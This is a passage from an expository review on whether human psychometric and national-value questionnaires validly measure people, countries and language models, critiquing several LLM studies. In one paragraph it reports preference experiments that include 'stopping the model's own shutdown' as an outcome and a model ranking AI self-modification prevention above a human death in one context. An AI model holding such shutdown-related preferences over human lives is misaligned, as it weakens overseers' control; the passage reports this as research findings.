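Sühr and colleagues had found the same tendency to agree in three earlier models. On their measure, a consistent respondent scores 0 and one who strongly agrees with everything scores 4. GPT-4 scored 0.6, higher than 89% of people, and GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 scored about 1.5. A stable habit of agreeing identifies a model as well as a stable trait would. Reproducible profiles therefore support treating models as a population, but they don't establish what the questionnaires measure in that population.

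### One model in several tasks

A panel with one row per model also assumes that each model has a single score. Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, tested this by changing only the task. They asked five models to choose between two countries on questions such as which has better "vibes" or a higher life expectancy. They posed each question either on its own or as part of writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. For each model and question, they compared every pair of contexts. The choices differed significantly in 37% of the 300 comparisons, where chance alone would produce about 5%. They also tested one model with reworded prompts and different temperatures. Rewording made a significant difference in 10% of comparisons and temperature in 5%, against 37% for context.

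Their other main experiment used 50 outcomes, such as averting a death in a given region, receiving a sum of money or stopping the model's own shutdown. They calculated a utility for each outcome from the model's choices between pairs, with a higher utility for outcomes the model preferred more often. The broad order of the outcomes barely changed between contexts, with an average correlation of 0.96 between rankings. Ratios of utilities, which earlier researchers had read as a model's exchange rates between lives and money, varied considerably. For the median pair of outcomes, the largest ratio among the five contexts was 2.47 times the smallest. That figure somewhat overstates the effect, since the largest of five noisy estimates will always exceed the smallest. The typical difference between two contexts was a factor of 1.55.

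Some of the changes would matter to anyone assessing safety. Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked "preventing AI self-modification" above preventing one death for six of seven world regions in the school essay, but for none of them when the question came on its own. The question on its own is also not a neutral average of the others, since all five models leaned further towards the richer countries of the Global North without context than they did on average.

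Didenko and colleagues found a similar mixture of stable order and moving detail when they varied the model's role. Claude Sonnet 4.5 came first or second in every role on both value dimensions, but a smaller model, T-lite, moved from 19th to 4th on one of them. (They always presented the two options in the same order, so a liking for the second option may have affected some scores.)

A claim about "the model's preferences" can mean its preferences in one stated context or its average preferences across several. In the second case, the contexts are also a sample, and a sample of five contexts is small.

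### Traits that describe differences among people

After choosing the unit, a researcher still has to establish whether a human trait applies to it. Personality psychologists arrived at the Big Five by studying how people differ. They gave many people a long list of descriptions, calculated the correlation between each pair of items across those people, and looked for a few dimensions that would reproduce the correlations. In the simple questionnaire model described earlier, the correlation between two items that reflect the same trait is the product of their loadings, if all variables are standardized. With loadings of 0.7 and 0.6, the correlation is 0.42. If "likes parties" and "talks a lot" correlate at 0.42 and neither correlates with "keeps a tidy desk", the analyst has a reason to posit one trait behind the first two items and another behind the third.

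Every quantity in this calculation is a difference from other people. If everybody were equally outgoing, extraversion would not appear in the results, even though people would still behave sociably. One respondent who fills in the form once produces no correlations. That person gets an extraversion score only because earlier research on other people established which items belong together and what counts as high. Borrowing those results is reasonable for a new member of the same population, but using them for a language model assumes that items which go together among people also go together in the model.

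The concept of general ability also comes from comparing people. In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman found that pupils who did well in one school subject tended to do well in the others, and he attributed this to a single general factor. A total score on an intelligence test is informative about a person because abilities are correlated across people, so someone with a large vocabulary is more likely to be good at arithmetic. A program may have an enormous vocabulary and be unable to add. Its total score would then describe neither ability, and the correlations found in people would be no reason to expect that it could add.

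### From many people to one person over time

In 2004 the psychologist Peter Molenaar described mathematically how variation across people can differ from variation within one person. A process is ergodic if variation across many individuals at one moment has the same structure as variation in one individual over a long time. This requires that all the individuals follow the same statistical rules and that those rules, including the average level, stay constant. People meet neither condition, because they differ from one another and they learn and age. Conclusions from variation between people therefore generally do not transfer to processes within a person (Bhattacharya 2026, *DTVEM-RE*). For example, most people in the diaries that Hamaker and her co-workers analysed showed fewer than five personality dimensions.

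In 2017, Aaron Fisher and his colleagues published a study of 40 outpatients with anxiety, depression or both, who had rated their moods and symptoms on a phone four times a day for about a month. The relationships among symptoms within individual patients differed substantially from the pattern in the group. In 2018, Fisher and colleagues extended this into a general criticism of research on human subjects, arguing that larger samples alone cannot solve the problem. Adding patients makes the estimate of the group pattern more precise, but it does not show that any one patient follows it.

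Bhattacharya reanalysed three of the ratings from the 2017 study (feeling down, worried and energetic) and estimated separately for each patient how strongly one rating predicted the next. The patients differed, and his method forecast the next rating modestly better than the alternatives he tried. The individual differences in this dataset therefore matter more for describing a patient than for predicting how the patient will feel in four hours.

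A language model meets Molenaar's stationarity condition better than a person does. With fixed weights, it starts each new conversation in the same state, so its answers to a given prompt should not drift until the developer changes something. His homogeneity condition is harder to meet, because different models have different weights, and variation within one model across prompts need not follow the dimensions on which models differ, let alone those on which people differ.

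### Human personality tests on models

Sühr and colleagues looked for the five human personality factors in GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2, using a 60-item version of the Big Five Inventory. When they repeated the questionnaire, the answers to most items did not vary, and items that do not vary have no correlations to analyse. So they made 100 respondents out of each model by giving it 100 short personas, such as a vegan with a marketing job who practises yoga.

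In human samples, the items for each trait form a clear block of their own. None of the three models reproduced these blocks. The researchers also fitted the five-factor structure directly and calculated the comparative fit index, on which 1 is a perfect fit and 0.95 the usual minimum. They compared the models with human answers to a similar questionnaire:

| Respondents | Fit of five factors | Internal consistency |
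|---|---|---|
| 100 personas, Llama 2 | 0.32 | 0.94 |
| 100 personas, GPT-3.5 | 0.36 | 0.72 |
| 100 personas, GPT-4 | 0.58 | 0.92 |
| People | 0.71 | 0.87 |

(The figures for models come from runs in which all the questions were in one conversation. The human figure for consistency comes from the Big Five Inventory itself.)

A model's failure to reach the usual minimum proves little, because people also miss it and 100 respondents is a small sample for 60 items. The comparison between rows is more informative, since all three models fit worse than people do. Llama 2 has the worst fit but the highest internal consistency, which researchers often cite as a sign of a sound test. The result concerns only the differences among personas that one model plays. It counts against reading a persona's score as a human personality score, but it does not show how models differ from one another or whether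 a model without a persona has steady dispositions of its own.

*Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (Song, Choi and colleagues, 2025) compares questionnaire results with the text that a model is likely to produce, without using personas in the main comparison. The researchers used 104 real requests for help or advice, each with five possible replies. In earlier research, 681 people rated how closely the replies matched their own thinking and filled in questionnaires. Their ratings and answers together showed which values and traits go with each reply in humans. The researchers then calculated how probable each reply was for eight open models.

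Two questionnaires about the same values ranked those values similarly for a given model, with an average rank correlation of 0.74, and two about personality traits had an average of 0.77. The correlations between the questionnaires and the probable replies were only 0.31 and 0.28 for values and 0.26 and 0.11 for traits. With just five traits to rank, the correlations for single models vary widely, from −0.80 to 0.90, but the gap also appears for the ten values. The replies were fixed in advance rather than produced in free conversation. They were at least plausible, since the likeliest of the five typically ranked fourth when the researchers mixed them with ten replies the model had written.

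The study also found that, within each model, the value or trait an item belonged to explained about half of the variance in questionnaire item scores, but for the replies it explained no more than a random grouping would. The questionnaires' wording seems to be part of the reason. When the researchers replaced obvious trait words in the personality items, so that "is talkative" became a description of someone who keeps talking after others have run out of things to say, the share explained fell from 49% to 24%. The drop for the value items was smaller and could be due to chance. A model can therefore answer related items similarly because their wording is related, without having a disposition that would also affect its advice to a user.

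Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, separate differences within models from differences between them. They tested 11 models on risk-taking in a card game, sycophancy (going along with other people's opinions), honesty about confidence, and implicit bias. Each model also answered a questionnaire under 54 conditions, which varied such things as the temperature and the system prompt. One of their analyses fits the equation

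behaviour = constant + *b*₁ × (score − model's average score) + *b*₂ × (model's average score) + noise

Here *b*₁ measures whether a model behaves differently in conditions where its score is above its own average, and *b*₂ measures whether models with higher averages behave differently from other models. In all eight pairings of a Big Five trait with a task, *b*₁ was practically zero (at most 0.05 in size), but some values of *b*₂ were large. Models with higher average neuroticism took fewer risks, as theories of human personality predict, with a coefficient of 0.63. For openness and implicit bias the coefficient was −0.96, the opposite of the prediction. For conscientiousness and honesty it was 0.68, but with 11 models this could easily be chance. Given what Didenko and co-workers report about small panels, even the first two results need confirmation.

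If the result for neuroticism holds up, it will help someone choose a cautious model from a list, but it will not help them make a given model more cautious by prompting it to sound anxious.

### The general factor across models

The same distinction applies to ability. A model that beats another on a mathematics benchmark usually beats it on programming and translation too. A factor analysis of a table with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark tends to find one strong general factor. This factor describes differences between models, but it can be mistaken for a general intelligence that each model has in some amount.

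A general factor derived from a table of models' test scores summarises differences among those models. Every model might have one mechanism for arithmetic and a wholly separate one for translation, both of which improve with more training. A small, a medium and a large model might then score 30, 50 and 70 in arithmetic and 40, 60 and 80 in translation. The two sets of scores correlate perfectly, so a single factor accounts for all the differences. Yet within each model, the arithmetic mechanism contributes nothing to translation. If the table included only models with equal training, the factor would disappear, although no model had changed. Godfrey Thomson raised a similar objection to Spearman in 1916, when he showed that many independent elements could produce the correlations that Spearman had explained by one general ability.

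*From Prompts to Constructs* describes a "factorial collapse" in which training leads a model to endorse almost every socially desirable statement on a questionnaire, so distinct traits merge into one general factor. That factor would reflect the training rather than a broad virtue.

Researchers would have to intervene on a model to find a shared faculty inside it. They could disable part of the network and see whether performance falls on every kind of task, or train the model further on arithmetic alone and see whether its translations improve. A general factor across models does not predict the outcome of either experiment. Even if neither experiment found a shared faculty, the factor would still correctly describe how the models differ and be useful for estimating a new model's result on one benchmark from its results on others.

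### Prediction without a human-like structure

That last use suggests a reply to much of the criticism of personality tests. Insurers charge drivers with speeding fines more because fines predict accidents, and they don't need to identify a trait that causes the fines. Similarly, a questionnaire score could predict what a model will do even if the model's answers lack the structure of human personality.

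Kocielnik and colleagues provide some support for this. Besides the Big Five, they used questions based on the Theory of Planned Behavior, which predicts a specific act from a person's attitudes and intentions towards it. When the questions and the task were in one conversation, the answers correlated with behaviour at 0.67 for honesty, 0.47 for sycophancy and 0.22 for risk-taking. The average across these tasks was 0.40, about what researchers find in people. The Big Five trait that best predicted behaviour reached 0.07. The Theory of Planned Behavior correlations were partly due to the model's earlier answers still being in the text it was continuing. When the questions and the task were in separate conversations, the correlation fell to −0.07 for sycophancy but only to 0.53 for honesty, and nine of the 11 models no longer showed a clear positive relation overall.

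For implicit bias, the more strongly a model stated an intention to categorise people without bias, the more stereotyped its associations were, with a correlation of −0.59 in one conversation and −0.66 in separate ones. A further analysis of matched pairs of conditions found a weak relation in the other direction. If stronger stated intentions do go with more stereotyped associations, the intention score is a good predictor, but anyone who took its label at face value would choose the more stereotyped condition.

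The reply therefore holds for particular scores that someone has checked against the behaviour in question, with the same kind of unit and in the circumstances where people will use the model. For a score to count as a measure of a trait, *From Prompts to Constructs* adopts the further condition that the attribute must exist in the system and that changes in it must cause changes in the score. A score can predict behaviour without meeting this condition, but it then gives no grounds for assuming anything else associated with the trait. A "conscientiousness" score that predicted how carefully a model checks its code would be useful, but it would be no reason to expect the model to meet deadlines until someone had tested that too.

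## National value dimensions and why one person has no score on them

Hofstede found his dimensions much as personality psychologists found the Big Five, by looking for questions whose answers rise and fall together, but each of his cases was a country rather than a person. In an essay for BBVA OpenMind, he recalls starting with more than 100,000 questionnaires from employees of IBM subsidiaries in 40 countries. As a trained psychologist, he first compared individuals, and only "after a long struggle" discovered that the data made much more sense when he compared the average answers of countries. The countries differed on a few dimensions that corresponded to basic dilemmas of human societies, such as how to deal with inequality.

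Hofstede states that these dimensions do not apply to individuals. He writes that questions whose national averages correlate strongly usually do not correlate across individuals, and that the relation may even reverse, because the individuals in a society often supplement each other. For example, one partner in a household might keep a secure job so that the other can take an interesting but risky one. The wish for security and the wish for interesting work would then belong to different people, even in a country where both are common.

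His later research on companies supports the point, because the same survey produced one set of dimensions for organizations and another for the people working in them. In the 1980s he and his colleagues surveyed 20 organizational units in Denmark and the Netherlands, using the IBM questions and many new ones. The units differed little in values and mainly in everyday practices, along six new dimensions such as tight or loose control. When Michael Bond and Chung-Leung Luk removed the differences between units and analysed the employees as individuals, they found six dimensions of personality, five of which resembled the Big Five.

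Hofstede and the personality psychologist Robert McCrae found that individualism accounted for 39% of the differences among countries in average extraversion. This too is a relation among countries, so it does not show that extraverts are individualists.

### The individualism formula

Researchers who want to repeat Hofstede's comparisons use his Values Survey Module, now in its 2013 version (VSM 2013). It has 24 questions, four for each of six dimensions. The individualism questions in Geert Hofstede BV's *Values Survey Module 2013 Questionnaire* (2013) ask how important it would be in an ideal job to have time for personal or home life (question 1), security of employment (4), interesting work (6) and a job that family and friends respect (9). Answers run from 1, "of utmost importance", to 5, "of very little or no importance". *Calibrated to Whom?* (2026) reproduces the formula:

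individualism = 35(*m*₀₄ − *m*₀₁) + 35(*m*₀₉ − *m*₀₆) + *C*

Each *m* is a country's average answer to the question with that number. Because low numbers mean high importance, a country scores as individualist if its people care more about free time and interesting work than about security and a respected job. The researcher chooses the constant *C*, usually to bring the scores between 0 and 100. It doesn't affect the difference between two countries' scores in the same study.

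The formula can also be applied to one person's answers instead of the averages. Each bracket can then be anything from −4 to 4, so before *C* is added the index runs from −280 to 280 in steps of 35. Suppose a woman rates security of employment as "very important" on Monday and "of moderate importance" on Friday. Her score rises by 35 points, or by 70 if she also rates free time one step more important. In Hofstede's published figures, the United States and Saudi Arabia differ by 66 points (91 and 25). Published scores mostly lie between 0 and 100, but at most three of the 17 scores a single respondent can get fall within that range, whatever the value of *C*. A person who gives all four questions the same answer scores exactly *C*, which the researcher chooses.

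The manual for the VSM 2013, by Hofstede and Michael Minkov, states that the questionnaire cannot be scored for individuals and is not a psychological test. It describes scoring oneself or others on the national dimensions as stereotyping.

Averaging across people makes the formula usable. Suppose that, within a country, answers to each question have a standard deviation of one step and answers to the four questions are uncorrelated. The index then has a standard deviation of 35 × √4 = 70 points for single respondents. Averaging 50 people, the sample size the manual recommends, reduces this to 70 ÷ √50, or about 10 points, but asking one person 50 times would not have the same effect. Averaging 20 people, the minimum that Luther and Brown take from the instructions, reduces it to about 16 points.

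### Matched samples

If a researcher surveys nurses in one country and bankers in another, the two averages will differ partly because of occupation, however large the samples are. Hofstede requires matched samples, so that the effects of age, education and occupation are roughly the same in both countries and cancel when the researcher subtracts one country's score from the other's. IBM suited him because its subsidiaries employed people in the same occupations, under the same corporate culture, in dozens of countries.

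*Replicating and Extending Cross-National Value Studies* (Hofstede, 2013) criticises a study that ignored this rule. Oliver Fischer and Ahmad Al-Issa had given an earlier version of the questionnaire to 329 students from seven Arab societies, all at one university in the United Arab Emirates. They were surprised that the results differed from Hofstede's scores for Arab IBM employees from around 1970. Hofstede replied that matching scores would have been more surprising, since the students differed from the employees in age, occupation and generation. He thought the comparison among the seven groups of students was more or less valid, because those groups matched one another.

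New results from the questionnaire should therefore not be expected to reproduce the published country scores. According to Hofstede, they usually reproduce the differences between countries. A researcher who surveys a single group, calculates its index and looks for the nearest country in Hofstede's tables is thus relying on a comparison that Hofstede rejects. The Culture Factor, the company that now publishes the scores commercially, writes in its *Frequently asked questions*, "Without comparison, a country score is meaningless."

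Published country scores also change. *Calibrated to Whom?* lists two published profiles of Saudi Arabia, with individualism at 25 in one and 48 in the other, and indulgence (how freely a society lets people enjoy themselves) at 52 and 14. In October 2023 The Culture Factor replaced its individualism scores, and the score for the United States dropped considerably. The company suggests two possible reasons, rising inequality and an original sample made up mostly of white IBM employees. Anyone who reports that a respondent is "close to the United States" therefore has to say which edition of the scores they used.

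### Whether the questionnaire works for countries

There is good evidence that the VSM 2013 is a poor measure of countries as well as of individual people. Gerlach and Eriksson (2021), in *Measuring Cultural Dimensions*, tested three of its six scales on 22,863 people, most of them students, in 57 countries. Every country had more than the recommended 50 respondents.

They first asked whether the four questions of each scale vary together from country to country. The usual measure is Cronbach's alpha. When all questions are on a common scale, it depends only on the number of questions *k* and the average correlation *r* between pairs of them:

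alpha = *k* · *r* ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1) · *r*)

Researchers commonly ask for an alpha above 0.70, which for four questions requires an average correlation of about 0.37. The average correlations in the table are calculated from the reported alphas with this formula. Power distance is the degree to which people accept that power is unequal.

| Scale | Alpha across countries | Implied average correlation between questions | Correlation with Hofstede's published scores |
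|---|---|---|---|
| Individualism | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.23 |
| Power distance | −0.71 | −0.12 | 0.17 |
| Indulgence | 0.31 | 0.10 | 0.28 |

The individualism questions are practically unrelated across countries, and the power distance questions are on average negatively correlated, as their negative alpha shows. Poor matching does not explain the result, since the alphas were still only 0.13, −0.34 and 0.37 when Gerlach and Eriksson restricted the analysis to the 8,620 female students aged 18 to 28. The samples do not seem to have been unusual either, since their country averages on another value, personal autonomy, correlated at 0.65 with those from nationally representative surveys.

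*An international study of the psychometric properties of the Hofstede values survey module 1994* (Spector, Cooper and Sparks, 2001) had already found poor reliability in samples from 23 nations and provinces. Averaging the answers within each sample helped only the scale for long-term orientation. Hofstede answered that the country scores were known to be valid, so the scales must be reliable, and that badly matched samples might explain the poor results. Gerlach and Eriksson call the first argument dubious, and it is certainly weak for the 2013 version, where the correlations with his own published scores are so low.

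A dimension may still exist even if a questionnaire fails to measure it. Hofstede's original individualism scores correlate at between 0.70 and 0.79 with four other measures of individualism or related values across 37 countries, according to the online supplementary materials for *Individualism-Collectivism*. All five measures evidently reflect something that differs between countries. The problem is more likely to be in the revisions of the questionnaire. Only one of the four power distance questions in the VSM 2013 resembles a question from the IBM survey, and that one had by far the strongest correlation with the published scores, at 0.54. An index calculated from the 2013 questions may therefore measure a different property from the older country scores, even though the two share a name.

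### The Inglehart–Welzel map and Schwartz's two sets of values

The best-known alternative to Hofstede's tables is a map of the world's cultures by the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel. It uses the World Values Survey, which interviews samples of adults in more than 100 societies. The standard version uses ten indicators. Five separate traditional from secular-rational values: the importance of God, whether children should learn obedience and faith or independence and determination, abortion, national pride, and respect for authority. The other five separate survival from self-expression values: happiness, trust in other people, acceptance of homosexuality, willingness to sign petitions, and whether economic and physical security should come before having a say.

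A factor analysis of national averages reduces the ten indicators to two dimensions, and a country's scores on them are its coordinates. Zero on each axis is the average of the cases analysed, so it is no more absolute than Hofstede's *C*. The researchers draw the borders around groups such as "Protestant Europe" and "Confucian" after the factor analysis, taking religion and history into account.

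Placing a person on this map makes more sense than giving them a Hofstede score. When Inglehart and Wayne Baker presented the two dimensions in 2000, they reported that the same pattern appears among individuals, although it is much looser there. The two dimensions account for about 70% of the variation among countries in the ten indicators and a good deal less of the variation among people. A devout, patriotic woman who supports legal abortion and thinks independence is the most important quality in children would land near the middle of the traditional axis, next to people with lukewarm views on everything. Such mixtures are less common among countries, so a country's middling position is easier to interpret.

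Schwartz went further and developed separate theories for individuals and cultures, using the same questionnaire answers for both. From correlations among individuals within each country, he derived ten basic values: power, achievement, hedonism, stimulation, self-direction, universalism, benevolence, tradition, conformity and security. From correlations among national averages, he derived seven cultural orientations, which form three contrasts: embeddedness in the group against intellectual and affective autonomy, hierarchy against egalitarianism, and mastery of the world against harmony with it.

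The same item can therefore measure different values in a person and in a nation. A person's rating of humility counts towards their score for tradition, and their rating of authority counts towards their score for power. When researchers average the ratings by nation, both items count towards hierarchy. So a researcher can use Schwartz's questionnaire to score a single respondent on the ten personal values, but not on the national dimensions.

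In 2010 Ronald Fischer, Schwartz and two colleagues compared the two structures statistically and found considerable similarity, along with some real differences. Hofstede's claim that the levels need different dimensions is therefore too strong as a general law, at least for Schwartz's items. Researchers still need data from both levels to find out where the claim holds.

### The dispute over applying national scores to persons

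Hofstede's warnings have had little effect. He cites a review by Kirkman, Lowe and Gibson (2006) in which 100 of 180 studies applied his national dimensions to individuals. The marketing researchers Paul Brewer and Sunil Venaik partly blame Hofstede himself and GLOBE, a similar project that surveyed middle managers in 62 societies. They argue that both projects warn against the ecological fallacy and then commit it in their own definitions and discussions. The complaint is fair, since Hofstede defines power distance as the extent to which the less powerful members of a society "expect and accept" inequality, which sounds like an attitude a person could hold. In *The Ecological Fallacy in National Culture Research* (2014), Brewer and Venaik add that the questions in the two projects' scales do not correlate among individuals or organizations as they do among nations.

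McSweeney (2013), in *Fashion founded on a flaw*, supports them and objects to the stronger claim that national culture causes individuals' behaviour. He cites a report that the chairman of DaimlerChrysler refused to put a Japanese manager in charge of a plant in India, where most of the workers were Muslim, because "Shinto culture" and "Hindu culture" did not go together. McSweeney also points out that questionnaires about values contain no observations of behaviour, so Hofstede's data cannot show that values cause it.

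His most useful evidence is how little of the variance in people's answers lies between nations. Hofstede calculated that nationality accounted for 4.2% of the variance in IBM employees' answers, and a review by Daphna Oyserman and her colleagues put the figure for individualism at 1.2%. At 4.2%, knowing someone's nationality reduces the typical error of a guess about their answer by about 2%. Single answers contain a lot of noise, so nationality probably matters more for people's settled values than these percentages suggest. But even if the share were three times as large, knowing someone's nationality would reduce the typical error by only about 7%. Also, if two values each have 4.2% of their variance between nations and correlate at 0.9 across nations, their correlation across persons could be anything from −0.92 to almost 1.

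McSweeney overstates his case when he says that there is no way to predict how badly the group and individual levels will diverge, because the share of variance between groups limits the divergence. His conclusion still holds for national values because that share is small.

Others have looked for conditions under which a cross-level claim is legitimate. If Grenness is right that the neighborhood model suits nations, Norway's average is a reasonable estimate of the average among Norwegian managers or Norwegian nurses. It still does not measure any individual manager or nurse, because the model concerns group averages and does not reduce the differences within each group.

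A more promising approach is to measure the person directly instead of inferring. In 2011, Boonghee Yoo, Naveen Donthu and Tomasz Lenartowicz published a 26-item questionnaire for individuals that covers five of Hofstede's dimensions. They selected items whose answers correlate across people. Individual scores of this general kind have some predictive value. In 2010, Vas Taras, Bradley Kirkman and Piers Steel combined 598 studies with over 200,000 participants and found an average correlation of 0.18 between people's cultural values and outcomes at work. Values predicted commitment to an employer better than personality and demographic traits did, but predicted job performance less well. These results justify using individual scores from questionnaires that researchers have tested on individuals, but not assigning Norway's score to a Norwegian or putting one person's answers into a formula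 meant for national averages.

José Alemán and Dwayne Woods tested whether the questions behind Welzel and Inglehart's value measures are related to one another in the same way among individuals in every country. They found that this was so only in a limited set of countries, and concluded that the scores were not comparable worldwide. Welzel and Inglehart defended country scores in 2016 by rejecting this test. They argued that a construct can lack coherence among individuals altogether and still have strong and important links with other features of countries, such as how democratic they are. On this view, an index of values works rather like a price index, which combines the prices of bread and train tickets even though they do not rise together.

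The argument is sound as far as it goes, and it fits Hofstede's findings from the IBM data. But correlations with other national features need careful interpretation, because a biased measure can also produce them. If people in dictatorships hide their support for free speech from interviewers, an index that includes support for free speech will correlate with democracy even if people everywhere value free speech equally.

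Welzel and Inglehart defend the country score by dropping the requirement that its components belong together in a person, so their defence does not support a score for a single respondent. The index has been validated only with country data, and anyone who calculates it for one person would have to show separately, with data on individuals, that it means anything at that level.

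## Language models scored on national value surveys

Since 2023, researchers have calculated national value indices for language models, usually without showing that these indices are meaningful for a single respondent. The conclusions their scores can support depend on how they used a model's answers to place it among countries, and on whether the model's score and the countries' scores are on the same scale.

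### From answers to a score

In *Cultural Alignment in Large Language Models*, Reem Masoud and colleagues put the 24 questions of the VSM 2013 to GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2. They asked each question with five different random seeds, averaged the answers, and entered the averages in Hofstede's formulas as if they were national means. For the questionnaire's six other questions, which are about the respondent, they assumed that the model had no gender or age and that its nationality followed the language of the prompt, so answers in English counted as American.

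They did not have Hofstede's constants, so they sensibly compared ranks instead of scores. The published order on individualism is the United States, Arab countries, China, and a model does well if its English, Arabic and Chinese answers come out in that order. Three regions make three pairs, and when there are no ties the measure of agreement, Kendall's tau, is

tau = (pairs in the right order − pairs in the wrong order) ÷ 3

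GPT-4's tau on individualism was 0.82. With the correction for ties, tau takes this value when the model's answers put two of the three pairs of regions in the right order and tie the third. A random order of three regions gives a tau of 0.33 or more half the time, though Masoud and colleagues see signs of "a strong understanding" in GPT-4's score. Averaged over the six dimensions, tau was 0.11 for GPT-4 and −0.06 for GPT-3.5. Random orders typically give an average about 0.26 away from zero, so neither average can be distinguished from guessing.

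Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2023) thought 24 questions too few, so for *CDEval* they had GPT-4 write questions on Hofstede's six dimensions in settings such as family, work and the arts. They checked the questions by hand and ended up with 2,953. Each question has two options, such as an individualist and a collectivist one. They gave 17 models six versions of each question. A model's score on a dimension is the average share of its answers that favor one side of that dimension.

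To compare models with countries, they divided Hofstede's country scores by 100 and treated the result as the same kind of quantity:

similarity = 1 ÷ (1 + distance)

The distance between the model and a country is the Euclidean distance across the six dimensions. GPT-3.5, questioned in English, had a similarity of 0.78 with the United States. But Hofstede's indices are not percentages, so an individualism score of 91 does not mean that 91% of Americans choose individualist options. A model that tossed a coin for every answer would score about 0.5 on each dimension and so match a country with 50 on every index almost perfectly.

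*CDEval* describes GPT-4 as tending towards individualism in its introduction, but calls the models' choices on that dimension ambiguous in its results section. GPT-4 chose the individualist option 56% of the time on average, with 63% for the arts and 44% for work. Hofstede's individualism questions are all about an ideal job, so the work questions are the closest to his, and GPT-4 leaned slightly towards collectivism on them.

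### People and countries on the cultural map

Tao, Viberg and colleagues (2023), in *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models*, placed five OpenAI models, from GPT-3 to GPT-4o, on a copy of the Inglehart–Welzel map. They told each model to answer as "an average human being" and asked it the map's ten questions at temperature 0. All the models except GPT-3 also answered under nine other wordings, such as "a typical person". For each wording, they expressed the answers as standard deviations from the survey average, multiplied them by the weights that define the two axes, and rescaled the results to map units. A model's position is its average over the wordings. The paper defines a model's cultural bias with respect to a country as the straight-line distance between their points on the map.

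Tao and colleagues derived the weights from individuals' answers, using a principal component analysis, a relative of factor analysis, on data from 393,536 people. The two axes accounted for 39% of the variation. They then averaged people's positions to place 107 countries on the map. They therefore calculated a model's position as they would a single respondent's, which avoids one fault of the Hofstede scores. However, the other points on the map are all national averages.

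GPT-4o was closest to Finland, at a distance of 0.20, and furthest from Jordan, at 4.10. If the analysis gave each axis a standard deviation of one among people, as is usual, then after rescaling that standard deviation is 1.81 map units horizontally and 1.61 vertically. Much of that spread is within countries, so an ordinary Finn is probably much further from the Finnish average than GPT-4o is. GPT-4o can therefore be close to the Finnish average without resembling any particular Finn.

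The study also tested cultural prompting, which asks the model to answer as someone born and living in a named country. GPT-4o's distance from Jordan fell from 4.10 to 0.36, but its distance from Finland rose from 0.20 to 2.43. The average distance fell from 2.42 to 1.57, and the distance shrank for 71% of countries.

Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, repeated the exercise with 12 models but fitted the axes to the averages of 88 countries. National averages vary less than individual people's answers, so a single answer tends to land further out on a map built from averages. Suppose answers to a ten-point question average 4, with a standard deviation of 3 among people and 1.5 among national averages. A model that answers 10 is then two standard deviations from the average on the scale for people, and four on the scale for countries. This may partly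 explain why GPT-4o mini had a horizontal position of 6.05 and two small Qwen models were off the top of the printed map. The difference in scale also weakens the apparent replication, in which GPT-4o's position of (3.66, 0.18) was close to the (3.35, 0.50) of the earlier GPT models.

Nguyen and Ahmad were mainly interested in noise. For each model and question, they calculated

noise-to-signal ratio = (spread across seeds + spread across prompt wordings) ÷ spread among models

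Each spread is a standard deviation, and the ratio was above 1 in 49 of 117 cases. Because the denominator is the spread among these 12 models, the ratio shows whether a question distinguishes them, not how close any of them is to a country. Replacing a neutral instruction with a friendly or combative one moved Mistral 7B by up to 2.41 map units, which is comparable to the distance between countries, but moved one of the Qwen models by only 0.11. Under neutral instructions, all ten models that answered enough questions to get a position were in the self-expression half of the map.

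### Fifty runs as a population

Luther and Brown (2025), in *The American Ghost in the Machine*, gave Hofstede's questionnaire to eight models under seven instructions, six naming a country and one mentioning only "an average person". They collected 50 questionnaires for each combination of model and instruction and called each set of 50 a population, for 56 populations in all. They set the temperature to its maximum to produce the variety expected among people.

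Llama 3.1 had an individualism score of 41.95 under four of the seven instructions and 6.95 under the other three. The constant in the scoring formula is 6.95, and a single respondent's score can only differ from it in steps of 35, so both of Llama's scores are ones that a single respondent could get. Averages of 50 varied questionnaires would rarely fall exactly on these steps, let alone all seven times. Llama almost certainly gave practically the same answers to the individualism questions every time, so its 50 questionnaires contained about as much information as one.

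The constant also makes a model's distance from a country depend on which other models are in the study. Luther and Brown chose it so that the midpoint between the highest and lowest of their 56 scores was 50, then calculated distance by adding up the differences between each population's six scores and a country's published ones. Without DeepSeek-V3.1, which had the highest individualism score, the constant would have been about six points larger, and every other model would have scored about six points higher on individualism with the same answers. The distances imply that Luther and Brown used the older American individualism score of 91, which The Culture Factor replaced in 2023.

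By this measure, five of the eight models were closest to the United States when the instruction named no country. GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 were closest to Iran. Few people would conclude from this that Llama has Iranian values, and the American results were calculated the same way, so they give no more reason to conclude that the five models have American values.

Naming a country reduced the total distance for seven of the eight models. For DeepSeek-V3.1 it fell 24%, from 1,037 to 792 (the paper reports 31% because it divides by 792). When Luther and Brown asked for the answers of an average French person, all eight models scored closer to the United States than to France.

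### An audit of advice

Jeripity Venkata scored advice, which is closer to what users receive than questionnaire answers are. Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each responded to ten personal dilemmas. For the United States, the prompts were in English and named no country. For nine other countries, each prompt had three versions: one in the local language, one in the local language with a sentence such as "I am from India", and one in English with that sentence. Two other language models rated each of the 840 responses from 1 for strongly collectivist to 5 for strongly individualist. Jeripity Venkata then subtracted a figure for the user's country, taken from a World Values Survey question matched to the dilemma and rescaled to run from 1 to 5.

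The average gap was +0.76, so the advice seemed more individualist than the users' compatriots. Japan was the only country with a negative gap, and the audit attributes this to outdated stereotypes of Japan in the training data. Separating the two parts of the gap suggests a different explanation:

| Users' country | Average rating of advice | Average survey figure | Reported gap |
|---|---|---|---|
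| Nigeria | 3.91 | 2.05 | +1.85 |
| India | 3.04 | 2.22 | +0.82 |
| Japan | 3.68 | 4.11 | −0.43 |

(The first two columns are averages of figures in the audit, and rounding accounts for the difference of 0.01 in the first row.)

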